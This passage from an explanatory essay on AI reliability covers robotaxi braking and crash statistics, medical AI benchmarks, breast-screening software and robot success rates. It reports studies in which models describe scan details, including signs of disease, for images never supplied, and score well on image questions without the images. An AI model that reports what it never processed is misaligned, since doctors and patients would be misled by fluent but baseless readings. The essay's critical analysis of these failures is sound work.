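where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and a the rate at which it slows. With a delay of half a second and firm braking (23 feet per second, every second), a car needs about 26 feet to stop from 17 mph and 12 feet from 10 mph. A car can apply this without recognising anything behind the SUV. It only needs to know which areas its sensors cannot see and how close it will pass to them.

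Applying the rule strictly would slow city traffic to a crawl, though, because almost any parked car could hide a child. Drivers slow down more beside a school at 8:30 in the morning than at midnight because they know when children are likely to be there. A self-driving car needs similar knowledge. More sensors reduce how often it has to guess, but some of the remaining guesses require common sense.

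### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's overall record is much better than these incidents might suggest. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, 2025) found that its driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities. The study is peer-reviewed, but Waymo employees wrote it. The pedestrian figure matches Waymo's claim of "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

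A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a serious weakness in one situation. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault, so those violations would not have raised its crash rate. Koopman says available data suggest Waymo is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, while Waymo says it is better. His post gives no calculation for the tenfold figure, so it is hard to assess. Even if he is right, Waymo's cars could still injure far fewer pedestrians overall than human drivers do.

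Average drivers are also an easier standard to beat than some others, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts two stricter standards, a driver who is always attentive and Koopman's careful driver who slows down in advance. Crash rates can show that replacing today's drivers with robotaxis would prevent injuries, but not that a robotaxi drove carefully enough on a particular street.

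Waymo's record of 56.7 million miles is too short to assess its death rate. There is roughly one death per 80 million miles on American roads, so average drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over Waymo's distance. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than average. Rates for rare types of crash are also hard to estimate. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the Santa Monica collision was the second in federal records in which a Waymo made contact with a child. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate.

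### Reading scans without looking at them

In medicine, some impressive AI test scores depend little on the images. Yu Gu, Jingjing Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the pictures from medical questions that were supposed to require them. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from about 81% to 68%. The text often gives a patient's age, symptoms and history, which a doctor would use too. But because the model can score 68% without the pictures, its 81% with them is weak evidence that it reads them well.

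In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad Asadi, Jack O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models described images in detail, including signs of disease, when nobody had supplied an image. A model without access to any images came top on a standard test of questions about chest X-rays. In a clinic, if an upload failed and the software didn't report it, a doctor could receive a fluent description of a scan that the model had never processed, and a small technical fault could lead to a medical error.

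Models can also rely on normal anatomy instead of the image. *Your Other Left!* (Wolf et al., 2025) tested whether models, including GPT-4o, could tell where organs lay relative to one another in scans, some of which had been rotated or flipped. The models often answered with the organs' usual positions. Those answers are right for most patients but wrong for a mirrored image or for one of the rare people whose organs are reversed, just as "four legs" is wrong for a five-legged dog.

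These were general-purpose models answering written questions, whereas the best clinical evidence concerns specialised software with a much narrower job. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by software. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

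Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. A follow-up in *The Lancet* in January 2026 counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening had missed. The software group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard screening group had 1.76. This showed that the new method was no worse, but not that it missed fewer cancers.

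The trial tested the software as part of a procedure in which at least one radiologist still read every scan, so it doesn't show that the software could safely work alone. It also doesn't show whether a chatbot can interpret a photograph of an X-ray that a patient uploads at home. However, the weaknesses of general-purpose models are no reason to reject the screening software, because it was built for one kind of image and tested on the patients it was meant for.

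### Two success rates for robots

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which the best general-purpose language model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid.

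Google DeepMind demonstrated models built for robots on one kind of factory job, where the parts and the layout change little. Artificial Analysis tested models not designed for robots on ten different tasks. A system could reach 96% on the factory job and fail most of the ten tasks, or do well on the ten tasks and be too clumsy for the factory. The 35-point gap therefore doesn't show that Google's robot is 35 points more capable.

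A simulator can leave out things that make real work harder, such as worn grippers, slippery packaging and changes in the light. It may also leave out help that a factory provides, such as trays that hold every part at the same angle. Comparing the two systems would require running both on the same robot and the same tasks, with the same rules about retries and human help.

With 100 episodes, the 61% has a margin of error of about 10 points even if the episodes were independent. It also doesn't show whether the failures were concentrated in a few tasks, in which case a buyer could still use the model for the others. The 96% doesn't show what happened in the other 4%, which matters because a robot can retry a failed grip, but putting the wrong part in a box may cause trouble much later.

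### When an error is tolerable

The acceptable error rate depends on how bad the worst likely failure would be, as well as the typical one. If a robot packs 1,000 parts a day and fails on 4% of them, and each failure takes a worker one minute to fix, the factory loses 40 minutes a day, which may be acceptable. A fleet of robotaxis that meets 1,000 stopped school buses a day and illegally passes one of them has an error rate 40 times lower. Most of its errors will do no harm, but it may eventually hit a child.

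Limiting where a system operates can make errors rarer, provided that something detects when it has left those limits. This is easy in a screening clinic, where the machines produce only one kind of image. A car can leave the conditions its cameras can handle without leaving the road, for example by driving into low sun, and its software has to detect the change. That may be harder than the original task, because glare that hides a vehicle can also hide signs that something is missing from the image.

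How much time a system has to recover depends on whether it can wait safely. A robotaxi that has stopped for a school bus can stay there while it seeks help, but a car travelling at 60 mph on a motorway would create a new danger by stopping suddenly. Slowing down in advance, such as when passing a line of parked cars, gives the system more time to recover if something goes wrong, but makes the journey longer.

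An independent check also needs time and evidence that the system lacks or has misread. Companies could measure how well their human checks work by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the questions staff normally receive. For Waymo, these might include buses with their lights partly hidden or washed out by the sun. If remote assistants missed one bus in 20, they would fail to correct the car in 5% of the cases where it needed correcting. The company should repeat the test as its cars improve, because people who rarely find mistakes tend to stop looking for them.
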